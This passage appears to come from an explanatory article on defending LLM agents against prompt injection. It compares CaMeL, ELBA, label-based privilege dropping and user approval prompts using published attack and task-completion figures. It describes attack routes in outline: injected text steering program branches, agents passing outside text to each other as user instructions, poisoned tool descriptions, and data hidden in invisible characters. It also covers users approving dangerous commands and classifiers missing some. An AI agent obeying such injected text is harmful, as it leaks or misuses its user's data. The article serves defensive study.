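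An attacker could still change the title, and Bob would then get the wrong file if he is allowed to read it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted text can also decide which of the program's existing branches runs. If Nadia had asked the assistant to alert her boss whenever the notes mentioned a deadline, a false deadline in the notes would trigger an alert.

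CaMeL's guarantees also apply only within a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents and found that one could pass outside text to another as part of a request. The second agent's planning model then treated the text as its user's own words. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately and to keep the labels attached. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the remedy added.

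### Security against finished tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests supported this claim on security but found that CaMeL left many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested it with four recent models on the part that simulates the messaging service Slack.

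| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Zhou and colleagues, policies on | 0 of 105 in each setting | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| Zhou and colleagues, policies off | 0 of 105 in each setting | 13 to 17 of 21 |

In the Slack tests, the policies reduced the number of completed tasks far more than the two-model design did. With policies on, Zhou and colleagues' own system, ELBA, completed more tasks than CaMeL, but the policies still cut ELBA's total from 14–18 tasks to 8–10.

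Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL's two-model design without any policies and found that it still lowered the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of professional work by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before the tool has run. The researchers had to document every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

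In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, object to how researchers usually count these losses. The tests treat a blocked call as a failure, while the unprotected agent used for comparison can act without asking anyone. Many real agents ask the user before any consequential action, so the team counted the approvals each design would need.

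With o3-mini, an agent that always asked for approval needed it about 48 times across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With labels, it asked only when a call failed a policy check, which reduced the number to 32 without reducing the share of tasks completed. FIDES, a system that also hides untrusted text in variables, needed 19 approvals. By this measure, strict checks reduce the user's work. However, no users took part, and the researchers assumed people would approve every request in a successful run.

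These designs also take time. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL, compared with 4.3 seconds for its own defence, which calls an extra model only in unclear cases. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of the 41 defences it surveyed involve extra computation.

Someone also has to write and update the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

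### Privileges that drop with each source

David C recommends a simpler rule, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email Nadia but can't open her files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either. This rule would have stopped SalesBleed, which began with a stranger's sales enquiry.

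Zhou and colleagues built a version of this rule into ELBA. The model writes its programs in Haskell, and the system labels every source of data. Reading from a source restricts what the program may do afterwards.

The AgentDojo attacks were too weak to test the rule, because all four models resisted them even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the model obey the attacker by giving the part of the agent that read an injection only the injected text as its task. This test suits a defence that assumes the model has been misled, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded with the policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them on. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

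If the rule were applied strictly, one stranger's invitation in Nadia's calendar would lower the assistant's privileges before it could email her boss. ELBA can avoid this by having a separate *subagent* do the reading, so that only the subagent's privileges drop. The subagent returns a sealed result that the main agent can pass on without opening. Unlike the reading model in CaMeL, the subagent can still use any tools that its lowered privileges permit.

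Labels also tend to become stricter as an agent combines sources. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. A summary of many files can have no permitted readers at all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that data can end up with every label, which makes the labels useless.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how strict labels spread through groups of agents, without running a language model. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly than when messages went through a coordinator. In groups of five agents, with four of a task's 20 tool calls introducing sensitive data, a central coordinator raised the share of calls made under a strict label by about five percentage points over the ideal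 arrangement. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement stopped it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need safe ways to relax a label. The simulation didn't measure how many tasks failed, so the practical effect may be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

Some products already have limits of this general kind. Zhou and colleagues mention Agent Origin Sets in Google's Chrome browser, which restrict which websites an agent can read or change.

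### When the user approves everything

Relaxing a label often means asking the user. With Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, Nadia could separately approve each action for the ten tasks in the email, or she could vouch for the email once, before the planning model reads it. Vouching saves her nine questions, but any hidden line in the email would then be trusted as much as the rest. Carelessly vouching for the email could therefore be worse than carelessly approving one action.

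Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

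The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work, so real users may do better. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, which supports Kolluri and colleagues' case for asking less often.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting bad plans rather than unsafe ones, but they seem to read a plan more closely than a command. This is encouraging for designs such as CaMeL, which decide the whole plan before anything runs.

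Even an attentive user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an email can carry confidential data in invisible characters, and that checking a draft is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop. Kolluri and colleagues add that an attacker who can't prevent the confirmation question may still influence its wording.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with a model that classifies each action as safe or risky. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, far more than the testers did. It still missed 11%, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

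### Permitted data with false facts

Labels and policies control where information goes and what it can trigger, but they don't verify that it is true. A stranger's invitation can put a false meeting in Nadia's schedule, and the assistant will send that schedule to her boss as she asked. If she asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the summary may include a fraudster's bank details, and no policy stops a payment to that account because Nadia makes it herself.

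Tracking sources helps when one of them is authoritative. Zhou and colleagues had an agent compile references on computer science topics and let it write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of publications. None of its 925 references had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. However, the agent would have copied any errors in DBLP.

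The guarantees also depend on what the designers chose to trust. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the planning model and the tools, as CaMeL does, so their work does not cover poisoned tool descriptions or hostile prompts that a user pastes in. CaMeL's planning model reads the tool descriptions before it writes the program, so the false description that redirected Cursor's emails could have influenced the plan. A policy on recipients might still have blocked the attacker's address.

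Coding agents are harder to protect in this way. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a model without tools reduces outside documentation to a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This leaves almost no room for an injection, but the agent loses every explanation and example. The design also doesn't filter the project's own code, which the agent has to read, so a renamed variable or an old flaw in that code can still lead the agent to write a new flaw.
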